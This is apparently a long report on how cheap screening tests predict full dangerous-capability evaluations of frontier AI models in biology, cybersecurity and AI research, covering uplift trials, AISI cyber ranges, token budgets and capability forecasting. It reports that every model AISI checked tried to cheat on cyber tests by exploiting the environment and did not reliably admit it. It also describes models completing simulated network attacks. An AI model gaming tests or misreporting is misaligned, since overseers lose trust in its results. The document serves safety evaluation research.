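#### Models from 2025

Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 arrived in August, when about two weeks of the trial remained. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written requests much better than the older models did. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

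That seems right for puzzles like choosing DNA fragments, but it is less certain for open-ended advice. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still saw the model give numbers that turned out to be guesses and play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while the others carried them forward, as a novice probably would.

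Wrong advice is the best-supported of these explanations and the factor most likely to have changed in newer models. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that a 2026 model is safe, but it is still good evidence that VCT scores overstated what novices could do at the time.

### Could a screen miss real uplift?

Screening in biology would miss a model that scores low on the test questions but gives people real help. None of these studies contains a clear case of this, but two results come close enough to show how it could happen.

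Zhang and colleagues included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The best model working alone scored 21% on it, and novices with access to several models scored 28%. The novices could compare the models' answers and keep asking questions. A screen that tests each model alone would underrate what a person with several models could do on such questions.

The other case is Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on the VCT, about the same as earlier models or slightly higher. But people who planned with it made a third fewer critical mistakes than people who used Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had relied on the VCT alone, it might have seen no reason to run a new trial. The difference in mistakes may be partly chance, and the model's other results would probably have prompted a trial anyway. Still, a model could become much better at handling vague requests or sticking with a long plan without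 answering many more exam questions correctly.

The lack of a clear miss isn't very reassuring, because hardly anyone has looked for one. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. That saves money, but lower-scoring models then go without trials, which is the verification bias described earlier. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed an uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

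Even the large trials provide little data for comparing VCT scores with uplift. Hong and colleagues let people switch freely between models, so their result can't be matched to any one model's VCT score. This design suits measuring the danger at a given time, since an attacker would do the same, but the whole trial adds at most one point to the comparison. A correlation needs many such points, from models that differ in ability.

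METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding another model is simple once participants have been recruited. A future trial could therefore check the screening test by giving one group access only to an older model with a low VCT score. With groups the size of Active Site's, the trial could detect only a large effect, but developers would most need to know about a large effect from a low-scoring model.

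### What a low score can still rule out

To judge how much a model helps novices, its score should be compared with what novices can achieve using the internet, which they would use if they didn't have the model. Companies used to compare models with human experts instead, and argued that a model was safe if it scored below them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with only the internet scored about 5% on the VCT. A model that scores 15% is well below the expert average of 22%, but it answers about three times as many questions correctly as those novices did. A model that scores 5% probably offers little help with laboratory troubleshooting beyond what people can already find. The 5% figure comes from ten people, so developers should treat it as a rough guide and leave a margin below it.

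On WMDP, the equivalent level is about 50%, since models can score that high without seeing the questions. A model near that level has shown almost no knowledge of the subject. But a model with web search can look up textbook facts it doesn't know, so the developer has to run the test with the tools that users will have.

A low score is convincing evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the test accepts every good answer. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which a model designs DNA that would get past suppliers' safety checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 targets, but this doesn't reassure Anthropic much, because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that wouldn't. A model could therefore score low because it found an answer the graders hadn't thought of.

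A low VCT score also shows only that a model is weak at troubleshooting in virology. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong on logistics, which the VCT doesn't measure. A model could be useless at explaining a failed experiment and still help someone organise the rest of a project. A developer therefore needs low scores on tests of each kind of help before it can rule out uplift overall.

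Frontier models no longer score low on most of these tests, so the argument is now mainly useful to developers of smaller models. Many of these developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone train the models further on biology. For such a model, a low score before release is enough only if the score stays low after the developer has tried that training.

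## Cyber: from short challenges to complete simulated attacks

In cybersecurity, a model can attempt a whole attack by itself on a simulated network, whereas a full evaluation in biology can require a laboratory and many human participants. Testers can therefore run a short screening test and a full cyber evaluation on the same model within days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for several models, and its results show fairly directly how well the screening test predicts the outcome of the full evaluation.

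### What each level of test costs and leaves out

The cheapest cyber tests to run are questions about security, often multiple-choice, because the answers are short. But the model doesn't have to use a tool, notice that an attempt has failed or try another approach. It may also have seen the answers in training, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns.

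A developer that screens with such questions needs to know how well they predict what a model can do with tools. The Forum lists more than a dozen evaluations that use knowledge questions, but gives no correlation between their scores and agentic results. The test results below don't provide one either, because they all come from practical tasks. Amazon and Google have run both kinds of test on the same models, so developers probably have the data to calculate a correlation. Until someone publishes one, the miss rate of a knowledge quiz in cyber is unknown.

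Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model searches for a hidden string, require the model to use tools. AISI has 95 short tasks of this general kind in four tiers of difficulty. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. At that average, running all 95 tasks five times would cost about $4,750. Each challenge tests one skill and specifies what to look for, so these challenges don't measure planning or the ability to string many steps together.

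A range is a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a newer, harder range cost $168 in computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A dozen such runs would cost about $2,000, less than half the bill for the short challenges. Most of the expense is probably in designing the range. AISI built the newer one with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it.

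Most ranges leave out the defenders. In The Last Ones, nobody monitors the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. It also describes one model picking up where a different model had left off, which testing each model alone would not show.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, has a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber, in which the model attacks real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. These challenges come closest to the real danger, but the model attacks a single product without a security team or company network around it.

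All of these tests measure what a model does alone. Most of the Forum's members have two cyber thresholds, one for automating whole attacks and one for helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. A cyber range is a full evaluation only for the first threshold. The second requires an uplift study, as in biology, and AISI didn't measure this kind of help on its newest range.

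### The same models on short challenges and on a range

During 2025, the short challenges still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones well. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's finding that models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines apprentice-level tasks as those requiring less than a year of experience, while expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

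No 2025 model finished The Last Ones. AISI's averages for three of them (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex) come from 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens and 5 runs each up to 100 million. None averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps.

The first complete simulated attack came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it. The expert-level scores below come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

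| Model | Expert-level challenges | The Last Ones completed | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | 16 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | none reported | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 0 of 10 | 16 |

AISI's April report gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks, so these scores can differ by a few points between reports. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap between the top two models is within the margin of error.

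The short tests predicted which models would do best on the range. The two models that finished it also had the two highest expert-level scores, and GPT-5.4 was well behind on both. The top two models swap places between the tests, but one extra success in ten attempts is too small a difference to be meaningful. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because only three models have both results, and chance alone would put the same model last on both tests a third of the time.

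The same goes for sensitivity. A trigger score of 60% on the expert tasks would have flagged both models that finished the range and no others in the table. But a screen that misses 30% of dangerous models would still catch both about half the time.

AISI also gave the older models less chance to do better than expected. It ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the range with at most 10 million tokens, although no model has ever finished with fewer than 30 million. Those two would very probably have failed anyway, but testers who save money by giving weaker models fewer tokens will tend to confirm that those models are weak.

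#### How much warning the short tests gave

The delay between success on short tests and a complete attack depends a lot on which short tests one counts. The first expert-level success came in April 2025, a year before the first complete attack. According to The Decoder, all leading models had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026, two months before the attack. Some had probably done so earlier. The expert-level tasks weren't saturated even in April 2026, when Mythos Preview still failed about a quarter of the time.

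A developer that had set its trigger at the first expert-level success would therefore have had a year to prepare its full evaluation, while one that waited for the expert tasks to saturate would have had no warning. At least in cyber, this favours setting the trigger at a low success rate on hard tasks rather than a high success rate on easy ones.

Results look different when tasks are measured by length instead of difficulty. AISI also has a set of tasks with estimates of how long each would take a human expert, and the longest estimate is 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task. By the time models could finish a cyber range, these tasks were almost too easy to measure their ability.

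AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for both the earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5. That improvement could easily be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would differ by that much or more about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. That result is harder to attribute to luck. A developer comparing the two checkpoints on the long tasks could hardly have seen an improvement, because the scores were already near 100%.

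### Why small gains on short tasks can mean large gains on long ones

Simple arithmetic shows why a range can separate models that short tests can't. If an attack has 32 consecutive steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is *p*³².

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
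| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Doubling the completion rate from 30% to 60% requires raising the success rate on each step by only about two percentage points, which would be hard to detect with a set of short tasks. This calculation simplifies real attacks, in which some steps are much harder than others and a model can often retry, but its results are fairly close. A model that finishes 30% of the time should average about 18 steps before it gets stuck, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

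Irregular has tested two OpenAI models at three levels, and its results fit this pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

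From Sol to Astra, the simple average across the three kinds of short task rises by about 7 points, while success on the long scenarios and real systems more than doubles. If a developer had used the short tasks to decide whether Astra was different enough from Sol to need its own full evaluation, a trigger set at a 10-point gain in the average would not have been met. OpenAI had much stronger evidence about Astra and rated it Critical, but a less careful developer with only the short tasks could have skipped the full evaluation.

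Difficulty ratings can mislead too. Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard ones (14%, 15% and 17%). Astra solved 63% of the easy ones but did better on the hard ones (39%) than on the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. A trigger designed on the assumption that models will progress through the categories in order could fire late.

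Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the long scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine them or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. For models that fail in this way, however, such tests would seem to overestimate capability. They underestimate it later, when a newer model learns to combine the tasks but its short-task scores can't rise any further.

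Avoiding detection is the exception in Irregular's results, with neither model close to saturation. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) criticized existing tests for often overlooking how attackers hide and keep their access. Most ranges also have no defenders, so a model could become much better at stealth without doing any better on most cyber tests, including both screening tests and full evaluations.

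#### From no successes to every run

Results on a full evaluation can change suddenly, as they did on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that, unlike The Last Ones, this range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to take control of the research part of a company's network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

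A setup error helped the two Astra models by giving them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security team. Even so, the models found their own route through the network, which was better protected than the one used eight months earlier, which Mythos Preview finished 3 times in 10.

Results went from failure in every run to success in every run with nothing in between, which is a problem for a developer because a safety buffer needs a score that rises gradually. A range scored pass or fail doesn't provide one, so nobody could tell from Sol's failure whether the next model would fail too. Counting steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, gives more warning than the solved-or-unsolved scoring under which Gemini 3 Pro got 11 of 12 and then 0 of 13.

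High scores also need checking. In a study of its own cyber tests, AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the task. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Cheating on a screening test mostly causes false alarms, but in a full evaluation someone has to read the records before trusting the result.

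### How a small token budget causes misses

A screen can also miss a capable model if the tester ends the run too soon. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical limit. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or an average of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a screen with a trigger score of 20% would fail to flag this model at any budget below about 14 million tokens, even though the model's ability is the same at every budget.

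In the actual tests, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Extra attempts don't make up for a low limit, because a model that must stop at 2.5 million tokens will always fail a task that takes 20 million tokens of continuous work.

The effect on long tasks is larger. AISI estimates the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time:

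| Model | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Current frontier (mid-2026) | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A tester using the small budget would report that the best models could manage a two-hour task, even though they could manage nearly two days of professional work with more tokens.

Adding a fixed allowance to every screening score won't correct for this, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. An allowance measured on last year's model will be too small for this year's. AISI found that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Suppose task length doubles every four months at 2.5 million tokens. At 50 million, it would then double every two and a half months. Over six months, that is growth of 5.3 times rather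 than 2.8 times, so a safety buffer based on the smaller runs would be far too small.

AISI has a reasonable argument for keeping the small 2.5 million limit, which is that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. A low limit delays this saturation, which helps a tester notice that a model has changed. It doesn't help rule out danger, because the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

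AISI addresses this by testing at several budgets and checking whether the success rate is still climbing at the largest. A developer could do this on a sample of its screening tasks. If the rate has levelled off, the screen's budget is probably large enough. If it hasn't, the developer should lower the trigger or pay for longer runs. Irregular suggests also using the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed. Its lowest value is a good estimate of what an attack would cost. For a screen, though, it makes sense to set the budget above the level that gives this minimum, because some of the hardest tasks take longer.

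AISI can't yet predict the result of an expensive run from cheap ones. It is working on methods, and researchers who forecast performance on software tasks face the same problem. A small screen can also give a misleading result because newer models do worse than the ones before them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A developer that picks only ten or twenty tasks to save money could happen to pick several of these and see a stronger model score lower.

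The compute budget matters less in some other fields. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code to see whether it fails. Models can nearly always do this in cyber tasks, so a low-compute cyber screen is more likely to mislead than a low-compute quiz.

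### How the Forum's members combine the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report draws on discussions among its member companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It suggests using training compute as a first sign of which models to examine, then comparing each one with a reference model on benchmarks to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. This is much the same as Google's screen, with a compute threshold added before it.

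For the deeper tests, the Forum names five tasks that hold attackers back: planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malicious software, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a well-protected target without human help. It asks whether the model does them much better than other available tools. No single test is likely to be conclusive, so developers should decide on the combined evidence, though the Forum accepts that nobody yet knows what combination is enough.

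An overall judgement that weighs different evidence each time is a sensible way to decide how dangerous a model is, but it makes the screen's accuracy harder to study. Researchers could in principle measure the miss rate of a fixed trigger score, whereas an overall judgement has no miss rate, or at least not one that stays the same from model to model.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes a more explicit order. A developer first compares the new model with older ones, then tests for the specific abilities whose absence holds attackers back, and simulates a whole attack if no obstacle remains. The developer may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results are close to an area of concern. The Forum adds that developers often run these steps in parallel or go back and forth between them.

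#### When to skip the screen

A developer that already knows its models are good at cyberattacks may have little reason to screen the next one. Neither Forum report says this outright, but the 2025 report makes two points that support it. A developer can give a new model the same safeguards as an earlier, similarly capable one, and it can put safeguards in place before it has test results and continue testing during a limited release. OpenAI took a similar approach in late 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach its High cyber threshold.

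The costs point the same way. A screen saves money only if

cost of the screen < share of models it clears × cost of the full evaluation

In the invented case with 40 checkpoints, the screen cost $200, cleared 80% of the checkpoints, and saved an average of $80,000 per checkpoint. A frontier developer's cyber screen now clears almost no checkpoints, so it saves little. At the rough prices above, five runs of AISI's short challenges would cost more in computing than a dozen runs on Zero Energy, so that screen would lose money even if it cleared every model. A smaller screen with a lower token limit would be cheaper but would miss more.

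A developer can safely skip the screen only if it still runs the full evaluation. Sol was already a strong model, and a developer that assumed Astra would perform similarly would have missed the jump on Zero Energy. Even when a developer knows its models have passed one threshold, it still has to find out whether the next model has passed a higher one, because safeguards that were adequate for Sol may not be adequate for Astra. The short tests are also still worth running for skills on which models remain weak, such as avoiding detection.

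Screens make more sense for developers whose models are some way behind the best ones. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cites AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months and expects some of them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Many developers of open-weight models can still save money with a cheap test if they set a low threshold for triggering the full evaluation and let the model use plenty of tokens.

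## AI research and software: predicting long tasks from cheap scores

Testers had little warning on Zero Energy because results went straight from no successes to only successes. Researchers who study software and AI research tasks have tried to avoid this problem by using a model's scores on cheap tests, which tend to rise gradually, to forecast how often it should succeed on long tasks. A developer could use the forecast as its screen and run the full evaluation once the predicted success rate is high enough. This works only if the forecasts are accurate for both new models and unfinished ones.

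### From many scores to one forecast

Forecasters usually start by reducing a model's results on many benchmarks to a single number for general ability, *C*. They then fit an S-shaped curve to models that have taken both the cheap tests and the long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(α + β*C*))

Here α reflects how hard the long tasks are, and β reflects how quickly success rises with ability. The curve is S-shaped because a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%.

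Suppose a model scores 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations above average on three cheap benchmarks. With equal weights, *C* is 0.7. If α is −3 and β is 2, the predicted success rate on long tasks is 17%. A model with a *C* of 1.5 should succeed half the time, and one with a *C* of −0.5 only 2% of the time. A tester who gave that last model 20 long tasks would most likely see no successes, but the benchmark scores would still show how much the model had to improve. A developer that wants to escalate when the predicted success rate reaches 20% should set its trigger at a *C* of about 0.8.

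*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) applied an early version of this idea to about 100 public models. A few underlying abilities explained most of the models' results, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. Some skills that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-curves. The paper also found that simpler, non-agentic tests could precisely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, which is what a screening test needs to do. But the models it studied came before today's reasoning models, which developers train much more heavily to work through problems step by step.

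The choice of *C* also matters. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) discusses two options. One is the first principal component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, typically around 80%. It stops rising once every benchmark in it is saturated.

The other is an Elo rating, calculated from people's choices between two models' answers. Elo doesn't saturate, but it measures a model only relative to the others in the pool. It also depends on what people like in a chat, which may have little to do with finishing a long task.

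The research group Epoch AI has since built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on whatever benchmarks it has been tested on and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks.

### How well the index predicts time horizons

Forecasters usually try to predict METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR fits an S-curve to the model's results as a function of human time and finds where success crosses 50%.

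When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI / 5)

A model that gained 10 points should therefore be able to complete tasks four times as long. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Epoch's predictions fit METR's measurements with an R² of 0.92, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.96.

Individual forecasts can still be far off. Epoch predicted a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, or about 4.5 index points. If a developer had set its trigger at four hours and relied on the forecast, it would have skipped the full test for a model whose measured horizon was above the trigger. A correlation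 of 0.96 allows errors of this size because the horizons of the models in the comparison span many doublings, so an error of about one doubling hardly affects the fit.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that a larger task set had reduced its upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The larger set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of those. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The true horizon of Opus 4.5 could therefore be closer to Epoch's forecast than to METR's estimate, and when the full evaluation is this noisy, it is hard to tell whether the screen is wrong.

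The choice of curve adds more error. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The usual curve depends heavily on how a model does on very easy tasks, and those results are weak evidence of how it would do on a task that takes a day.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced it with a more flexible curve, using results from 26 AI models and 228 tasks. The new curve did better in cross-validation, in which researchers predict hidden results from the rest and score the predictions. It also showed that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

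This is a problem for a screen made of short tasks. A model that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold. A developer that extrapolates from the first jump will expect the second too soon and get a false alarm. A developer that sees no progress on tasks of several hours just after the first jump may wrongly conclude that progress has stalled.

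Length also explains only part of what makes a task hard. METR cites GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A screen with just a few two-hour tasks could easily draw most of them from one of those groups.

### When a hazard test mostly measures general ability

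A single number for general ability works because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so one test predicts another only slightly better when both cover the same subject, such as coding.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks also correlate strongly with general ability, and warned that developers could pass off ordinary progress as progress in safety. If a hazard test such as WMDP has this strong correlation, a more capable model will tend to look more dangerous on it even without any special ability in biology.

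A developer can check how much its screen adds. Suppose that, across a set of models, a hazard screen correlates at 0.8 with the full evaluation. That sounds good. But suppose also that general ability correlates at 0.9 with the screen and at 0.85 with the full evaluation. The partial correlation, which compares the screen with the full evaluation among models of equal general ability, is

(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.15

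Among equally capable models, the screen would be almost useless for telling which are dangerous, so the developer could have used the general index instead and saved money.

That may be good enough when the danger grows with general ability, as the danger from automated AI research probably does. It fails for a model with unusual strengths. If engineers train an otherwise mediocre model on virology data or network attacks, its general score may barely change. The hazard test then has to detect the specific skill, and a correlation measured across ordinary models doesn't show whether it can.

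### Released models and checkpoints of one run

Almost all of these correlations come from released models, but screens mostly have to compare checkpoints from a single run, which are much more alike. If the index scores of a developer's checkpoints are only a fifth as spread out as those of the models in Epoch's comparison, range restriction lowers the correlation from 0.96 to about 0.56. In the invented case with 40 checkpoints, a screen with that correlation would miss more than 40% of the dangerous ones.

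Much less evidence comes from within a single training run. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included a graph of unnamed internal models on a capability index. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and inferred that each pair were checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year.

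If that inference is right, the gap between two checkpoints can be far smaller than the 4.5-point error in Epoch's forecast for Opus 4.5, so a developer couldn't reliably use the index to predict which checkpoint would do better on long tasks. The index is more reliable over a whole run, or when a developer compares checkpoints made several months apart.

Comparing checkpoints within a training run has some advantages that forecasts across companies can't rely on. The developer can keep the prompts, tools and token limits identical, and errors shared by all the checkpoints cancel out when it looks only for change. But the developer can't assume that the link between screening scores and performance on long tasks stays the same as training goes on.

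### What post-training does to the forecast

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can break that link. In the invented example, suppose it teaches the model to recover from mistakes and keep working, which the three short benchmarks don't measure. *C* stays at 0.7, below the trigger of 0.8, but α rises from −3 to −1.5, which raises the success rate on long tasks from 17% to 48%. The screening test would miss this improvement, and adding more short benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't prevent that.

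Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning and giving them more computing power to answer. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. Many cheap screens impose similar restrictions, so they could miss the gains that matter most for agents.

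Some effects of post-training are easier to predict. Ruan could forecast how much models gain, as their general ability improves, from reasoning step by step or from answering several times and taking the most common answer. A developer could add the predicted gain to a raw checkpoint's score. But months of training on agentic tasks may change a model far more than these techniques for using a finished one, and a correction measured on last year's training methods could be much too small.

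A better approach is to post-train a few early checkpoints with little compute, run the long tasks on them and measure how much α has changed. This takes more work than a quiz but much less than a full evaluation of every checkpoint.

### Training loss as a screen

Loss is the only measure developers have for every checkpoint from the first day of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using loss to compare models across companies. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, these losses mean the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then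 to 47%.

Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. This is the main problem with using loss to rule out danger, because a developer can't set a trigger score without knowing beforehand what a model can do at a given loss.

#### How loss missed three years of progress

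Loss also has a poor record of detecting change. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Yet OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking a High rating for biological risk in 2025. If it had compared that model with GPT-4 by loss alone, it would have seen little reason to run a full evaluation. Loss screening would therefore have missed a very large change, though not necessarily a dangerous one, since the rating was a precaution.

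Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first phase of training, but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit based on loss would therefore need other measures beside it.

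#### The acceleration in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

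A safety buffer based on the old trend would have allowed for a fall of 0.011 over six months, but the actual fall is now about 0.078.

How long the new rate will last depends on its cause. OpenAI mostly credits its long-term investments in research and computing, and automation to a lesser extent. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, similarly suggests that two years of delayed improvements arrived at once, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. If so, the pace could slow once the company has used up the backlog. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Still, it would be unwise to set a safety buffer that relies on a slowdown before one appears in the loss.

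Loss is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable, so this floor isn't zero. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30. Near the floor, a small change in loss may represent a large gain in ability, so a trigger set in equal steps of loss would come too late.

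Losses are hard to compare across companies because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Checkpoints from one training run are much easier to compare, but the choice of text still matters, because loss on code may be a poor guide to a model's knowledge of virology. A developer should track loss on text from each area of danger and use it to decide when to start practical tests, not to decide that a model is safe.

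### Long test tasks and real research

A forecast of METR's time horizon only predicts results on another test, whereas the capability threshold for AI research usually concerns how much of the real work a model can do. OpenAI has published some unusually direct evidence on that.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 23% of staff research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. An S-curve drawn through each month's two rates, plotted at the middle of their time ranges, gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

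METR's figures are far higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate, where horizons estimated from ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do.

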